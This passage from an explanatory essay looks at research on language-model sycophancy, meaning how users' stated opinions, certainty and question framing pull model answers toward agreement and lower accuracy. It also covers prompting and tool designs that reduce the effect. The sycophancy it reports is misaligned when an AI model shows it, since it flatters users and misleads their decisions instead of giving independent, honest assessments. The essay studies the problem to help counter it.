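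Sycophancy also increased with the user's apparent certainty, from plain statements to "I believe" to "I am convinced". If overconfident people write as confidently as they feel, they will get the most agreement, and withholding their opinion should help them most. This is an inference, though, because the experiment used artificial messages.

Developers can also make this change for the user. UK AISI found that having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy much more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The abstract of *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) reports a similar result for six models. Telling the models to avoid sycophancy helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having them consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and they still responded to real evidence. Changes made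 by developers would reach overconfident users who see no need to change how they ask.

Models answer less accurately when users withhold a correct opinion. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 openly available models on about 42,000 factual questions. Every model was most accurate when the user suggested the right answer, least accurate when the user suggested a wrong one, and in between when the user gave no opinion. Wrong opinions expressed as "we think" reduced average accuracy the most, from about 57% to 28%. Opinions that users said they were unsure of had the least influence.

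The user loses less than the models' drop in accuracy suggests. If the manager already has the right answer and the model repeats it, the model is counted as correct but she learns little. If she withholds her answer, the model will agree with her less often when she is right, but its opinion will be more independent and more likely to expose her mistakes. An uncertain person who is often right may still do worse, because the model will sometimes give a wrong answer that her suggestion would have prevented, and she may adopt it. She can reduce this risk by comparing the two answers and checking further when they differ.

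The wording of a question can also reveal an opinion. "Why will the second warehouse be profitable?" assumes that it will be, and Botas and colleagues found more sycophancy when a task took a claim for granted. The manager could instead ask whether a retailer in her position should open a second warehouse, keep one or rent temporary space. She should leave out her preference but include the ten-year lease and the contract that ends in June, since the tool can't otherwise take them into account.

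She could then start another chat and ask for comments on her own reasoning. Keeping the two requests separate seems sensible, because telling GPT-4 to do its own analysis first didn't seem to work in Everett and colleagues' trial. However, the experiments on wording measured models' replies, so they don't show whether people who ask this way make better decisions or look for more contrary evidence afterwards.

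### The case for and against, without a verdict

A person can also ask for the strongest arguments on both sides. This counters selective support because the reply has to include some contrary evidence. Users may not mind the breadth, since people in Leung and Urminsky's experiment on ageing found broader answers just as useful as narrower ones.

Listing arguments for and against a plan can mislead someone who counts the arguments without considering their strength. Suppose the manager is 70% confident in her plan, and a tool gives her two points for it and one against. The points for it, low rents and faster deliveries, each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in its favour. The point against it, the letter from her biggest customer, has a ratio of 4 against the plan. If the three points are independent, her odds should fall from 7:3 to about 1.3:1, which lowers her confidence to 57%. If she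 only counted the points, she would think the evidence favoured her plan by two to one.

A more careful tool would therefore show how strongly each piece of evidence supports each hypothesis and leave the conclusion to the user. It might list the customer's letter under "one warehouse is enough" and explain why the letter is much less likely if demand is growing. The user would then have no verdict to adopt or approval to reassure her. The tool could still mislead her by its choice of evidence, especially if it knows which hypothesis she prefers. *More Isn't Always Better* suggests a related design, in which AIs debate and the user then sees a structured summary of pros and cons. The researchers did not test this design and warn that filtering out too much disagreement could hide useful differences.

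Leaving out the verdict also has a drawback when the AI is more accurate than the user. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study became more accurate after they saw an AI's answers and sources. With the sources alone, they might have corrected fewer mistakes. An uncertain person could also struggle to decide from a balanced list, and might ask another chatbot for a verdict.

An overconfident person can instead read the evidence against her view and give it too little weight. Rollwage and colleagues' findings on brain activity after confident decisions suggest that this could happen even in someone with no personal stake in the answer. The tool could ask her to estimate how much each item should change her confidence before it shows its own estimate. A large gap between the two estimates would show her which evidence to look at again, but whether this would change her mind needs to be tested.
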